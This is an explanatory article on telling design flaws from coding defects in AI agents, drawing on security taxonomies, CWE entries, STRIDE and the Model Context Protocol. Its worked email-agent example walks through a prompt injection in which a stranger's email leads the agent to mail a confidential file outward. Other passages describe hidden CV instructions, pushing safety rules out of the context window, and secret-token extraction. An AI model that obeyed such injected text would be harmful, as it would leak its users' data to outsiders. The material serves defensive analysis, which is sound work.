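# Architectural and Implementation Vulnerabilities in AI Agent Systems, and How to Tell Them Apart

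## What are architectural and implementation vulnerabilities in an AI agent?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It may search a mailbox, open files, run commands or send messages for its user. Like other software, agents sometimes leak data or run an attacker's commands, and most of the causes are either implementation or architectural vulnerabilities. An implementation vulnerability, or coding defect, is a weakness that exists because the code departs from a design that would have been secure. A mistyped permission check is one example. An architectural vulnerability, or design flaw, is a weakness that remains even when programmers implement the design exactly as intended. One example is a design that lets anyone who can email the agent also give it orders.

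The distinction between architectural and implementation vulnerabilities predates AI agents. When it launched a centre for secure design, the IEEE Computer Society (2014) observed that most released software contains both implementation bugs and design flaws, and that the field had put more effort into finding the bugs. The distinction is harder to apply to agents because their central component, the model, is neither a design document nor code that a programmer wrote line by line.

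### The parts of an agent and the path of a request

The model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It keeps nothing from one call to the next, so everything it works from has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and holds its credentials. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) describes this code as a loop that calls the model repeatedly, each time with new material such as the result of the last tool call. Tools are the functions the scaffold can run, and credentials are the passwords or access tokens that make outside services accept its requests. Memory is a store outside the model that holds notes or past conversations, which the scaffold copies back into the context window.

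Suppose a user types a request for a summary of the morning's mail.

1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the descriptions of the available tools, anything relevant in memory, and the user's request.
2. The model produces text that names a tool and its arguments, here a call to list the messages that have arrived since midnight.
3. The scaffold parses that text, applies whatever checks its developers wrote, and calls the mail server with the user's credential.
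4. The mail server returns the messages, and the scaffold adds them to the context window.
5. The model runs again over the longer text and produces either another tool call or an answer.
6. The scaffold displays the answer.

When the scaffold adds the messages, it puts text written by strangers in the same context window as the developer's instructions. Web pages and shared documents enter the same way. Google's *Focus on Agents*, which maps an agent's components and their risks, adds some less obvious routes. A third-party tool may come with a deceptive description, and malicious text that reaches memory can continue an attack in later sessions. The scaffold also has to cut text when a conversation outgrows the window, and Wibowo and Polyzos describe attackers who chat harmlessly until the developer's safety rules are cut from the beginning.

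The agent uses authority whenever the scaffold calls a tool. A mail server, for example, receives a valid credential, but the credential doesn't show whose request led to the call. Displaying the answer can also expose data, because an application has to fetch an image from a web address to show it, and Google warns that an agent can leak private data inside such an address. The model outputs only text, and every effect on the world passes through the scaffold, so there is always a place where ordinary code could refuse a request if designed to do so.

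Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic first published. The specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), distinguishes hosts (the applications that contain the model and open connections), clients (the connectors inside a host) and servers (the services that supply data and tools). The July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), makes the protocol stateless, so each request carries its own version and capabilities. The protocol makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and obtaining consent. A developer who connects an agent to a mail server that another company wrote also takes on that company's tool descriptions and mistakes.

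### What counts as a vulnerability

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines a vulnerability as a flaw or weakness in a system's design, implementation, or operation and management that someone could exploit to violate the system's security policy. A security policy specifies what must not happen and which attackers the system must guard against. Without one, it is hard to say that anything has gone wrong. For example, an agent that forwards a contract to an outside address has done its job if its owner asked for that, but has leaked the document if a stranger did.

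Only five of the eighteen definitions in *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mention a security policy. One of the others is just "the inability to withstand adversity". But we need the policy to tell an architectural vulnerability from an implementation one, because we can't claim that a design would have been secure without saying what it would have been secure against.

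Two public catalogues track such faults. CVE gives an identifier to each recognised vulnerability in a product. CWE lists the types of weakness that underlie vulnerabilities, regardless of product.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust. MITRE's *CWE-501*, which covers violations of these boundaries, describes a trust boundary as a line drawn through a program, with validation code to let data cross it safely. A program violates the boundary when it mixes trusted and untrusted data in one structure or message, and programmers then lose track of which data has been validated. An agent's prompt fits that description almost by design, since it combines the developer's instructions and strangers' emails in a single text. Components also can't determine for themselves how far to trust one another. The Software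 Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University makes this point about Java programs and leaves it to whoever deploys the application to define the boundaries, with the help of a system-wide security policy. Wibowo and Polyzos would treat every memory store in an agent as a trust boundary.

### Confused deputies, prompt injection and forged requests

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is induced to use it by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it stored usage statistics, and it also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. A user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy maintains that the output code was correct when it was written and became wrong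 only when the company gave the compiler permission to write in that directory. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for each write.

Prompt injection occurs when a language model follows text from an untrusted source as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the system to approve him for interview, and the model follows it. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

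Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a server send a network request to an address the attacker chooses. The server may be inside a private network, where it can reach machines that the attacker cannot. Agents that fetch web pages routinely send network requests. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, its catalogue entry for prompt injection, lists a framework in which injected text forced the service to retrieve data from an arbitrary address, so prompt injection can be used to carry out SSRF. A name like SSRF describes what the attacker achieves, whether the cause is a programmer's faulty check on the address or a design that never included one.

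### An email agent that fails in two ways

A hypothetical AI agent works for a sales team. It summarises the team's shared inbox, may read files in the folder `/team/sales`, and can send email so that it can answer routine enquiries. The security policy has two rules. The agent must not open any file outside `/team/sales`, whoever asks, and no file may go to an outside address unless a team member has asked for it. The attackers considered here are strangers who can write to the inbox, and team members who are curious about files that do not concern them.

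The design requires the file tool to refuse any path outside the permitted folder. The programmer implements this by checking whether the path begins with the characters `/team/sales`, but `/team/sales-pay/2026.xlsx` also begins with them. When a team member asks the agent to summarise that file, the check allows the path and the agent lists her colleagues' salaries. The scaffold's credential gives access to everything under `/team`, so nothing else blocks the request.

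This is an implementation vulnerability, and the fix is small. The programmer changes the check so that it resolves the file's real location and compares whole folder names. The design can stay the same because it already excluded the salary file, and users lose no function they were entitled to. The programmer can also write a test that requests files from neighbouring folders and fails unless the tool rejects the requests. Narrowing the credential so that it opens only `/team/sales` would also be a sensible design change, but enforcing the policy's first rule requires only the code fix.

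Now suppose the programmer has fixed the check and every line of code does what the design asks. A stranger sends the inbox what looks like an order enquiry, but further down it contains an instruction to send the team's discount list to the stranger's address before summarising anything. A team member asks for the morning summary, and the scaffold adds the stranger's message to the context window with all the others. The model produces a call to open the discount list, which the check correctly allows because the list is in `/team/sales`. The model then produces a call to send the list to the stranger's address. The mail tool confirms that the address is well formed and the credential is valid, and sends the email. The agent has broken the policy's second rule even though every function behaved as specified. This is the same failure as with Hardy's compiler, because the agent used the team's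 authority on behalf of someone who had none.

The code here follows the design, so the designers have to change what the agent is able to do. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's information it is processing. A stranger cannot send out the team's files, so an agent that has just processed a stranger's email should not be able to either. The scaffold could enforce this by withholding the mail tool for the rest of that run. A milder change would hold every outgoing attachment until a team member approves it, in line with Google's advice to require user approval when an agent acts on the user's behalf. Both changes are made in ordinary code outside the model, and both have drawbacks. Withholding the tool ends the automatic replies. Approvals take up attention, and someone who has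 to approve forty messages a day may stop reading them.

Telling the model instead, in its standing instructions, to ignore any orders it finds in emails may make the attack fail more often, but whether the file leaves still depends on how the model responds to a cleverly worded message. MITRE describes a comparable case, a joke-telling agent whose instructions contain a secret token. The first remedy is to add an instruction to refuse any request for the token. MITRE then suggests a design change that keeps secrets out of the instructions altogether, since a user may be able to get back anything in the model's input. After that change, the model can't reveal the token even if it ignores its instructions.

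### Failures that neither term covers

The email agent can also fail when its design is sound and its code is correct. The operator might set the permitted folder to `/team`, and a correct path check would then allow access to the salary file. Shirey puts this kind of unsafe configuration in a third type of vulnerability, operation and management, alongside design and implementation. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, likewise says they can arise anywhere from the design phase to deployment. Unsafe configuration is not always clearly separate from a design vulnerability, since the operator could fairly blame the designers if `/team` was the default setting.

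The other source is the model's learned behaviour. A model resolves an ambiguous request according to its training, not a rule that a programmer wrote. Google gives the example of an agent that shares private data by emailing the wrong "Mike". "Vulnerability" is an awkward word for this error because no attacker was involved, although someone who knew of the tendency might exploit it to receive the data. Developers cannot fix the error by correcting a line of code in the model. They can retrain the model, reword its instructions without being sure that this will work, or change the design so that the scaffold asks the user which Mike she meant. The older headings fit the model badly. MITRE lists failure to account for malicious inputs during training under "Implementation", alongside missing input validation, although the two are different kinds of mistake.

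### What the difference decides

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, distinguishes design flaws from implementation defects in *A04:2021* (2021), its entry on insecure design, because the two have different root causes and remedies. OWASP adds that even a perfect implementation cannot fix an insecure design, because nobody created the controls it needed.

The programmer who maintains the file tool has to fix the path check. A patch solves the problem for every customer who installs it, and other vendors' agents are safe unless their programmers copied the code or made the same mistake. The mail tool that forwarded the discount list has no faulty code to correct, so whoever owns the product has to decide which of its abilities to restrict. If the mail tool arrived through MCP, that decision may involve the server's developer, the host's developer and perhaps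 the protocol's designers, who may never have spoken to one another. Any other agent that processes strangers' mail and can send files unsupervised is exposed to the same message, however carefully its programmers worked. A company that hears of the path-check defect should install the update, but if it hears of the forwarding flaw, it should check all its other agents for any that take in outside text and can also send files out.

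## How do security researchers classify the causes of vulnerabilities?

Researchers began sorting security failures by cause in the mid-1970s, when two projects collected flaws in operating systems. The RISOS project at Lawrence Livermore described 17 flaws in three systems and put each into one of seven categories, such as incomplete checking of parameters. The Protection Analysis project at the University of Southern California recorded more than 100 errors from six systems and eventually reduced its ten categories to four. Its researchers hoped to automate the search for further flaws, but this proved difficult, and their database no longer exists.

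In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) at the US Naval Research Laboratory recounted this history and set out to leave a more lasting record. They documented 50 flaws from published sources and classified each by how it entered the system, when it entered and where it appears.

### How, when and where a flaw arises

Landwehr and colleagues compare a secure system to a set of fences with guarded gates. A validation error is a failure to check all the credentials of someone passing through a gate. A serialization error lets an attacker change something after it has been checked but before it is used. A domain error is a hole in the fence. The faulty path check in the sales team's email agent would be a validation error. These errors are all accidental, but programmers also introduce flaws on purpose, and not always maliciously.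 For example, a remote debugging feature may later give an intruder a way in.

Classifying flaws by when they were introduced comes closest to the distinction between design and implementation. Landwehr and colleagues traced 22 of their 50 cases to requirements, specification or design and 15 to source code. They attributed nine to operation, three to maintenance and one to object code, the compiler's machine-readable output. They warn against applying these proportions to software in general, because they chose old cases that were already public and did not sample them at random.

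They give an example of a requirements flaw from an early operating system. To handle some input and output, its most privileged program executed code stored in memory that ordinary users controlled. By the time anyone recognised the danger, removing the feature would have made the system incompatible with a lot of other software, so the flaw stayed.

Landwehr and colleagues blamed the specification for a flaw if the code clearly did what the specification asked. If the flaw was visible in the code and they couldn't confirm that the code matched the specification, they blamed the code. They admit that some of these decisions were difficult. Under this rule, flaws are also more likely to be blamed on the code when the specification is missing or vague, since nobody can confirm that the code matches it. If a company wrote down very little about its agent's design, most of the agent's flaws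 would be classified as coding defects, including those that any other programmer would have reproduced.

*A Software Flaw Taxonomy* reports a different objection, that Landwehr and colleagues count viruses as flaws, when the flaw is actually the defect behind the virus. Even that defect can be hard to name, because a feature that is a flaw under one security policy can be a requirement under another. Landwehr and colleagues give the example of letting users install their own programs. They consider this unsafe in air traffic control, but they think it would be ridiculous to stop the owner of a personal computer from doing it.

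### Why one flaw can receive several labels

*A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies* (Bishop and Bailey, 1996) argues that these schemes classify flaws inconsistently, because an analyst can describe one flaw at several levels of abstraction and its class changes with the level. The paper contrasts this with the classification of animals and plants, which always puts two animals of the same species in the same groups.

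UC Davis (2026) still uses two old Unix flaws to teach students how classification schemes differ. One was in fingerd, a service that answered remote queries about a machine's users. It copied each request into a fixed amount of memory without checking the length. An attacker could send a request too long for this space and make the machine execute part of the request as code.

Someone reading the program sees a missing length check, which the scheme of Landwehr and colleagues classifies as a validation or boundary error, introduced when the source code was written. Someone studying the whole machine sees that it could execute memory meant only for data. The scheme classifies this failure to separate data from code as a domain error, introduced during design. Both descriptions are accurate, and each suggests a repair that would have stopped the attack.

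The other flaw is in xterm, a program that displays a terminal window. Xterm ran with administrator privileges, so it checked whether the user had permission to write to a log file before opening it. Between those two steps, an attacker could replace the log file with a link to a file that only the administrator may change. Viewed from the program, this is a coding mistake, because the programmer assumed that nothing would change after the check, but viewed from the operating system, it is a weakness in how programs refer to files, because the same name can point to different files from one moment to the next.

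Bishop, in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, responds by breaking each vulnerability into what he calls primitive conditions. He hypothesizes that preventing these conditions also prevents vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered yet. The forwarding attack on the sales team's agent would have at least three: a stranger's text reaches the model, the model follows it, and the mail tool sends a file without anyone's approval. The designers can block the attack by removing whichever condition is easiest to prevent, without agreeing on which one was the real cause. Landwehr and colleagues similarly remark that security breaches, like accidents, typically have several causes. But a list of conditions doesn't settle who should have prevented the attack, which is often what a customer wants to know.

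### McGraw's bugs and flaws

Gary McGraw, a software security specialist and former chief technology officer of the firm Cigital, has used a simpler division since 1999. His *Getting Past the Bug Parade* separates bugs in the code from flaws in the design. Reviewers can find bugs by reading the code or running a scanning tool. His standard example of a bug is a call to `gets()`, a C function that accepts as much input as an attacker sends. To find flaws, reviewers have to study how the whole system fits together. His examples of flaws include misused cryptography and access rules that break down between tiers of a system.

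McGraw also claims that each kind accounts for half of all security problems. In the column, he supports this with "in my experience (and in Microsoft's)". A chapter from his book, InformIT's *The Role of Architectural Risk Analysis in Software Security*, opens by stating the 50% figure as fact. In 2014 he repeated it in an announcement by the IEEE Computer Society, and in the next sentence welcomed the society's new Center for Secure Design as a chance "to gather real data". eWeek's *Developers, Academia Team Up on Manual for Secure Software Design* then reported the even split as the group's finding, although it was a practitioner's estimate. The estimate may still be about right, but McGraw's appeal to experience includes no sample or counting rule that readers could use to check it.

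The consultancy @stake examined 45 e-business applications. According to eWeek, @stake attributed the "vast majority" of vulnerabilities to design, but also concluded that better coding and quality control could easily prevent them. If better coding would prevent them, @stake was probably not using "design" in McGraw's sense, and we can't use its result to judge whether his estimate is too low.

Bugs are also easier to find than flaws. McGraw (2023), in *Avoiding the Top Ten Software Security Flaws*, says that companies can buy good tools for finding bugs, but usually look for flaws by gathering some clever people in a room. He cites an industry survey in which only 12.5% of firms had a process for finding flaws. Records of known vulnerabilities will therefore tend to overstate the share that are bugs.

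McGraw describes bugs and flaws as two ends of a spectrum, and his 2023 slides show why some cases fall in between. He puts `gets()` at the bug end, but elsewhere in the slides he calls C's notorious string functions a symptom of a flaw. The labels differ because he has changed the level of description, as Bishop and Bailey would expect.

Omissions are also hard to classify. In a reply on a secure coding mailing list, McGraw (signing as gem, 2011) listed ambiguous specifications and errors of omission alongside attacker-in-the-middle attacks, which he uses elsewhere as an example of a flaw. Landwehr and colleagues lean the other way, saying that programmers working from inadequate specifications misunderstand what other parts of the system expect, and that these misunderstandings appear as flaws in the source code.

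McGraw disagrees with Landwehr and colleagues about underspecified designs, which permit both secure and insecure implementations. When a programmer picks an insecure one, McGraw would blame the design, while Landwehr and colleagues would often blame the code. The disagreement matters for agents because MCP leaves it to each host's developers to enforce security policies.

### The 2014 list of design flaws

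McGraw told eWeek that participants in the Center for Secure Design's first workshop had to bring examples of real flaws. They grouped the examples and chose the ten largest groups, according to ADTmag's *Bugs Are Bad, But So Are Flaws* (2014). Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, including Landwehr and McGraw, published the resulting list in *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* (2014). The list reflects what experienced people had seen in their own organisations, and each entry is written as advice.

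One entry tells designers to "earn or give, but never assume, trust". It mainly concerns client software, such as a web page or a phone app, which runs on a machine its user controls. Designers go wrong when they store a secret in the client or assume that the buttons on the screen limit what a user can send to the server. Arce and colleagues advise treating data from an untrusted client as compromised until proven otherwise. If sensitive data has to go to the client, the system should be able to survive its loss, for example because the data expires and no secret is shared by every client. An agent that connects to someone else's MCP server is in a similar position, since another party controls what the server sends back.

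Another entry tells designers to keep data strictly separate from control instructions and never to process instructions from untrusted sources. Arce and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, an attack on programs that use the database language SQL. A program may build a database query by joining its own commands to a name typed by a visitor. If the visitor types characters that end the name and begin a new command, the database runs that command. Programmers can prevent this by neutralising those characters every time they build a query, but Arce and colleagues prefer interfaces that accept commands and data separately, so that security doesn't depend on every programmer remembering to do this. If only a risky interface is available, they suggest wrapping it in a safer one.

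McGraw's column lists SQL injection as a bug, but the report he co-wrote discusses it under a design flaw. Both classifications are defensible, because a query that lacks the necessary precaution is a mistake in one line of code, while an interface that requires programmers to take that precaution hundreds of times is poorly designed. In his 2023 notes, McGraw applies eight of the report's ten entries to machine learning. He gives no machine learning example for the separation of data from instructions, although an agent's prompt mixes the two.

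### What a CWE entry records

MITRE lists the taxonomy by Landwehr and colleagues, along with earlier work by Bishop, among the sources for CWE, its catalogue of weakness types. Each entry has a field called "modes of introduction", where MITRE lists the phases of a product's life when that type of weakness can enter, rather than choosing a single cause. MITRE also publishes selections from the catalogue, called views. CWE-701 collects weaknesses that can arise during design, and CWE-702 collects those that can arise during implementation. Many entries appear in both because MITRE lists both phases for them.

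The entry for SSRF, CWE-918, is one of these. The fault lies in the design if the designers of an agent's page-fetching tool never considered which addresses should be off limits, and in the code if the design prohibits private addresses but the programmer's check misses an unusual way of writing one. An analyst would correctly assign CWE-918 in both cases.

CWE-306 covers missing authentication, where a system lets someone use a critical function without checking who they are. MITRE places this under architecture and design and describes it as the omission of a security measure. McGraw agrees, and calls forgetting to authenticate the user the easiest flaw in the world. But a programmer can also introduce this weakness into a sound design, for example by leaving the login off one of a server's twenty functions when the design requires it for all of them.

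MITRE again lists both phases, design and implementation, for prompt injection (CWE-1427). A designer may give the model trusted and untrusted text without distinguishing between them, or a programmer may leave out validation that the design called for.

A CWE label identifies the type of weakness in a product. To find out how the weakness got there, someone has to compare the code with the design. CWE lists the phases in which each type of weakness can arise, so an analyst who uses those phases to calculate the share of design flaws is only counting possible origins.

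### Sorting AI weaknesses by component and layer

Recent schemes for AI mostly classify weaknesses by location. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, breaks a generative AI system into components, from the training data through the model's internal layers to the interfaces that people use. It identifies 31 classes of vulnerability and argues that most differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws, because they often come from the way a model learns and not from a discrete coding error. Developers can only partly patch many of them, so the report recommends treating some as structural risks that developers have to contain through safeguards and monitoring.

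"Structural" in this sense overlaps with "architectural" but does not mean the same thing. A tendency that comes from statistical learning may persist through several versions of a model, whatever its developers intended. An agent's designers can still decide what the model can access, so a structural weakness in the model becomes a design flaw in the agent only if they give the model too much authority.

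Knowing where a vulnerability is also doesn't identify its cause. Alhajjar and colleagues consider training data the component with the greatest overall risk, since poisoned data can affect a model's behaviour long after training. But a company might let in poisoned data because its process never included a check on where the data came from, or because a programmer wrote that check badly. The weakness would be in the training data in both cases, but the company would have to change its process in the first case and its code in the second. Alhajjar and colleagues call for clear criteria for cataloguing AI vulnerabilities.

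*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) applies the same approach to agents. It reviews 85 papers and arranges 13 types of vulnerability in four layers: perception, brain, action and interaction. For example, it places prompt injection in the perception layer and tool misuse in the action layer.

They also tested whether two people would classify the papers in the same way. A second reviewer independently coded 15 of the 85, and the two agreed on the vulnerability 94% of the time. Because people sometimes agree by luck, Hossain and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa:

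κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They report a kappa of 0.88, which implies chance alone would produce agreement about half the time.

This is a high score from a small sample. How they counted is also unclear, since 94% doesn't correspond to a whole number of papers out of 15. More importantly, the reviewers were deciding what each paper was about. Two people can agree that a paper concerns prompt injection and still disagree about whether a designer or a programmer caused the problem. The score also doesn't show how consistently analysts would assign CWE labels to faults in real products, where they must choose from several hundred types.

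The sales team's email agent has a coding defect in its file tool and a design flaw in its mail tool, and both belong to the action layer, so knowing a vulnerability's layer doesn't identify its cause. The stranger's message also crosses layers, since it enters through perception and causes harm through action. Hossain and colleagues attribute the insecurity of agents to weak isolation between layers. That may well be right, but their counts by layer can't confirm it, because a coding defect in a tool would be counted in the same layer as a design flaw in that tool.

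*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) proposes a common taxonomy for MCP security because existing tests use incompatible ones. It lists 23 methods of attack in seven categories, each matched to a type of attacker and to one of four places where an attack can occur: the tool interface, the communication channel, the server, or the combination of several tools. In the paper's example of an attack on a combination, one tool reads files and another sends email. Neither is malicious alone, but an attacker can use the pair to steal data, as the stranger did with the sales team's discount list.

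Bishop and Bailey's objection applies to this taxonomy, because an instruction hidden in a tool's description fits two categories. It fits "description injection", in the category for tool poisoning. It also fits "prompt injection via tool", in the category for context manipulation, because Acharya and Gupta define that attack as malicious content in tool descriptions or results.

Their category of "protocol-level vulnerabilities" includes session hijacking, in which an attacker captures or guesses the identifier of someone else's session, even though the protocol may not be the cause. If a protocol permits guessable identifiers, the protocol needs to change, but if it requires random ones and a programmer numbers the sessions 1, 2, 3, only that server needs a patch.

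## Which tests separate a design flaw from a coding defect?

To diagnose a failure, an analyst compares the implementation that failed (I) with its design (D) and with the security policy it broke (S). This formalisation is the reference's own. S specifies both the attackers and the forbidden outcomes, so I meets S if none of those attackers can cause any of those outcomes. An implementation conforms to D if it does everything D requires and nothing D forbids. The failure shows that I does not meet S. The diagnosis depends on whether other implementations of D would have met it.

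- If every implementation that conforms to D meets S, then I must depart from D, and the fault is an implementation vulnerability.
- If no conforming implementation meets S, the fault is architectural.
- If some conforming implementations meet S and others do not, the design is underspecified.

The design of the sales team's email agent required the file tool to refuse any path outside `/team/sales`. Any tool that met this requirement would have protected the salary file, so the faulty path check was a coding defect. If the design had required only that the tool "check the path" before opening a file, one programmer might have compared whole folder names, while another might have confirmed only that the file existed. Both programs would follow the design, but the second would not protect the salaries.

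Nobody can inspect every program that conforms to a design D, so most practical tests are ways of finding or imagining individual examples. If even one conforming program is secure, the fault is not architectural. An insecure conforming program shows that following D does not guarantee security.

The definitions work only under two conditions. First, it must be possible to build D. If it isn't, no implementation conforms to D, and it is vacuously true both that every conforming implementation is secure and that none is. Second, the analyst must consider one failure at a time and ignore differences between programs that are irrelevant to it. Otherwise, almost every design would count as underspecified, because no document forbids every harmful thing a programmer might add.

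A product can also have both a design flaw and a coding defect. If the implementation departs from an underspecified design, correcting it to match the design may still leave it insecure, because the design permits both secure and insecure versions. The diagnosis should mention both problems.

### How the policy, the attacker and the level of the design change the verdict

Whether the same code is vulnerable can depend on the policy. If the company publishes everyone's salary internally, an agent that lists those salaries to a member of the sales team hasn't violated the company's policy. The path check still departs from the design, so the programmer has made a mistake, but it is a vulnerability only under a policy that protects the file.

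Changing who can attack the system has a similar effect. The email agent's mail tool would be safe from strangers if only colleagues could write to the inbox. If the company later opens the inbox to the public, the design becomes unsafe even though the code hasn't changed. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* makes the same point about systems not designed for the internet, which raise new security concerns once they are connected to it.

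D has to be specific enough to describe controls, meaning which component checks what and when. For example, "The mail tool holds each attachment until a team member approves it" is a control that a programmer can build and a reviewer can look for. If the email agent's design instead said only that no file may go to an outside address unless a team member has asked for it, it would repeat S. Every conforming implementation would then meet S by definition, and any leak would count as a coding defect.

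Controls can also sit at different levels. In MCP, a client uses a feature called roots to tell a server which directories to work in. A guide to client features, Model Context Protocol (2025), describes roots as a way to coordinate clients and servers and "not a security boundary". Servers "SHOULD" respect roots, which in standards is a recommendation, and the guide leaves enforcement to the operating system because a client cannot control the code a server runs.

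Suppose a policy forbids access outside the roots, and a server ignores them. If D is the protocol, the design is underspecified, because D permits both this server and one that stays inside its roots. But Anthropic's own filesystem server comes with a README. According to the copy in Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, the server adopts the client's roots as its allowed directories and restricts every operation to them. If D is that README, a version of the server that operates outside its roots has a coding defect.

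The right level depends on the purpose. A customer who wants Anthropic to repair its server should use the README, while a company deciding whether it can safely connect to servers from unknown developers should use the protocol. The analyst should choose the level, write down S and its attackers, and list the controls in D before looking closely at the failure. Otherwise the analyst can easily describe the design in whatever way gives the expected verdict.

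### Comparing the code with its documented intent

The most direct test is to compare what the program does with what its developers intended it to do. Their intentions may appear in a specification, README, comments, automated tests or error messages. A mismatch is evidence of a coding defect.

The relevant documents are those in force when the code was released, because later revisions can mislead. The June 2025 Model Context Protocol specification stated that roots "define the boundaries of where servers can operate". The current text calls them "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism", and the July 2026 revision deprecated the feature. An analyst with only the current text might excuse a server written under the earlier wording.

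Some developers write the documentation last and describe what the program already does. The code will then match the documentation even if the program contains mistakes. Where the documentation is vague, the analyst may blame the code by default, as Landwehr and colleagues did.

### Imagining a perfect implementation

An analyst can also imagine a program that does exactly what D requires and ask whether the attack would still work against it. If it would, the fault is in the design. This test follows from OWASP's point that perfect code can't supply a control nobody designed, and designers can use it before anyone writes the program.

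The analyst may imagine safeguards that the design doesn't include. Asked to picture a perfect mail tool, most people would probably picture one that asks for confirmation before sending the discount list to a stranger, although the email agent's design includes no such step. To catch this mistake, the analyst can name the requirement in D that stops the attack each time the imagined attack fails. If there is no such requirement, the analyst has unknowingly improved the design.

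Another difficulty with imagining a perfect model is that a design that depends on one may be impossible to implement. A model that never obeyed a stranger's email would keep the discount list safe, but perhaps nobody can build it.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a paper on failures in agents, separates contingent failures, which better engineering can probably address, from fundamental ones, which may require a new architecture. In one of its examples, an agent leaks information into public channels. Engineers can give the agent a private workspace, but it may continue to leak if it does not keep track of who can see which channel. This division differs from the one between coding defects and design flaws, because contingent failures include those that come from immature design. Adding a private workspace, for instance, is a design change, even if it is an easy one.

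### Examining repairs, other products and substitutes

A repair gives the analyst a second version of the program to compare with D. If the repaired version still conforms to the original design and now meets S, the design has at least one secure implementation, so the fault was not architectural. If the developers had to remove a feature or add a control, the design is the more likely cause. Repairs can mislead because vendors may release a redesign as an ordinary patch or block only the reported attack.

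Analysts can also test products that unrelated teams built to the same design. If one of them resists the attack, that rules out an architectural flaw. Failures in several products are weaker evidence, since their programmers may all have made the same mistake. The analyst also has to confirm that the products share a design, because the one that resists may have a control that the design doesn't include.

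An analyst can also replace part of the agent and repeat the attack. For example, the analyst can replace the model with a short script that issues the same tool call. If the call succeeds, neither the scaffold nor the tool blocks it, whichever model the agent uses. The analyst can also try several models and count how often each one follows the attacker's message. If the counts differ, the agent's security depends on the model's behaviour. But a model that resists the tested message may still follow another, so a run of failed attacks does not show that the design is safe.

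Replacing an ordinary component can also mislead, because the replacement may add a new control. Suppose the email agent's developers moved the file tool into a container, an isolated environment holding only the folders they chose to share. The tool could no longer reach the salary file, but the path check would still be faulty.

*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) also classifies vulnerabilities by the model's role, separating those that the model's actions trigger from ordinary software flaws in the same ecosystem. Its benchmark contains 41 model-triggered vulnerabilities and 75 ordinary flaws. In tests of 20 combinations of agent and model as automatic repairers, the model-triggered vulnerabilities were consistently harder and more costly to repair. Knowing that the model is involved therefore helps in planning a repair, but it doesn't identify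 the cause, because a model can trigger a coding defect, as the email agent's model does when it requests the salary file.

### Drawing the system and listing what it trusts

Threat modelling is a systematic way to look for missing controls, often before anyone has attacked the system. *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes the company's process as four steps: drawing a diagram, listing threats, choosing mitigations and verifying the result. Microsoft intended it for engineers with only "a modicum of security expertise".

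The diagram shows how data moves between people or outside systems, the program's processes, and its data stores. The analyst then marks the trust boundaries. Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* requires authentication, authorization and validation for every flow across such a boundary. The receiving component should check who is making a request, whether that party may make it, and whether the data is acceptable.

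Next, the analyst goes through the diagram with a list of threats. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* uses the six categories that make up the acronym STRIDE:

- spoofing, or pretending to be someone else
- tampering, or changing data without authorization
- repudiation, or not accepting responsibility for an action
- information disclosure
- denial of service
- elevation of privilege, or gaining permissions one should not have

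For the email agent, it helps to list the trust the design assumes at each trust boundary crossing and the control, if any, that justifies it.

- Mail from strangers enters the inbox. The design assumes nothing about the senders, since anyone may write.
- The scaffold copies messages into the context window. The design assumes that the model will treat them only as material to summarise, and no control enforces this.
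- The model requests a file. The design assumes that the model may ask for the wrong one, so the file tool checks the path.
- The model requests an outgoing email. The design assumes that a team member wanted it sent, but the mail tool checks only the form of the address and the validity of the credential.

Two STRIDE categories apply to the mail tool. A stranger's order can pass for a team member's (spoofing), which lets the stranger use the team's authority (elevation of privilege). The tool does some authentication and validation, since it checks a credential and an address. But the design lacks authorization, because no component checks whether the person behind a given request may send that particular file.

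A missing control at a trust boundary suggests a design flaw, while a control that exists but fails suggests a coding defect. The STRIDE category doesn't separate the two, because the salary file and the discount list are both cases of information disclosure.

Diagrams mislead in two main ways. One drawn from the design documents shows the file tool's path check as a control but not how the programmer compared the paths, so the reviewer may not examine the comparison. A diagram can also omit a risk because of an analyst's assumptions. For example, analysts who treat the team's folders as trustworthy storage will not ask who else can put things there, a question that turned out to matter in Anthropic's filesystem server.

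### The filesystem server flaws of 2025

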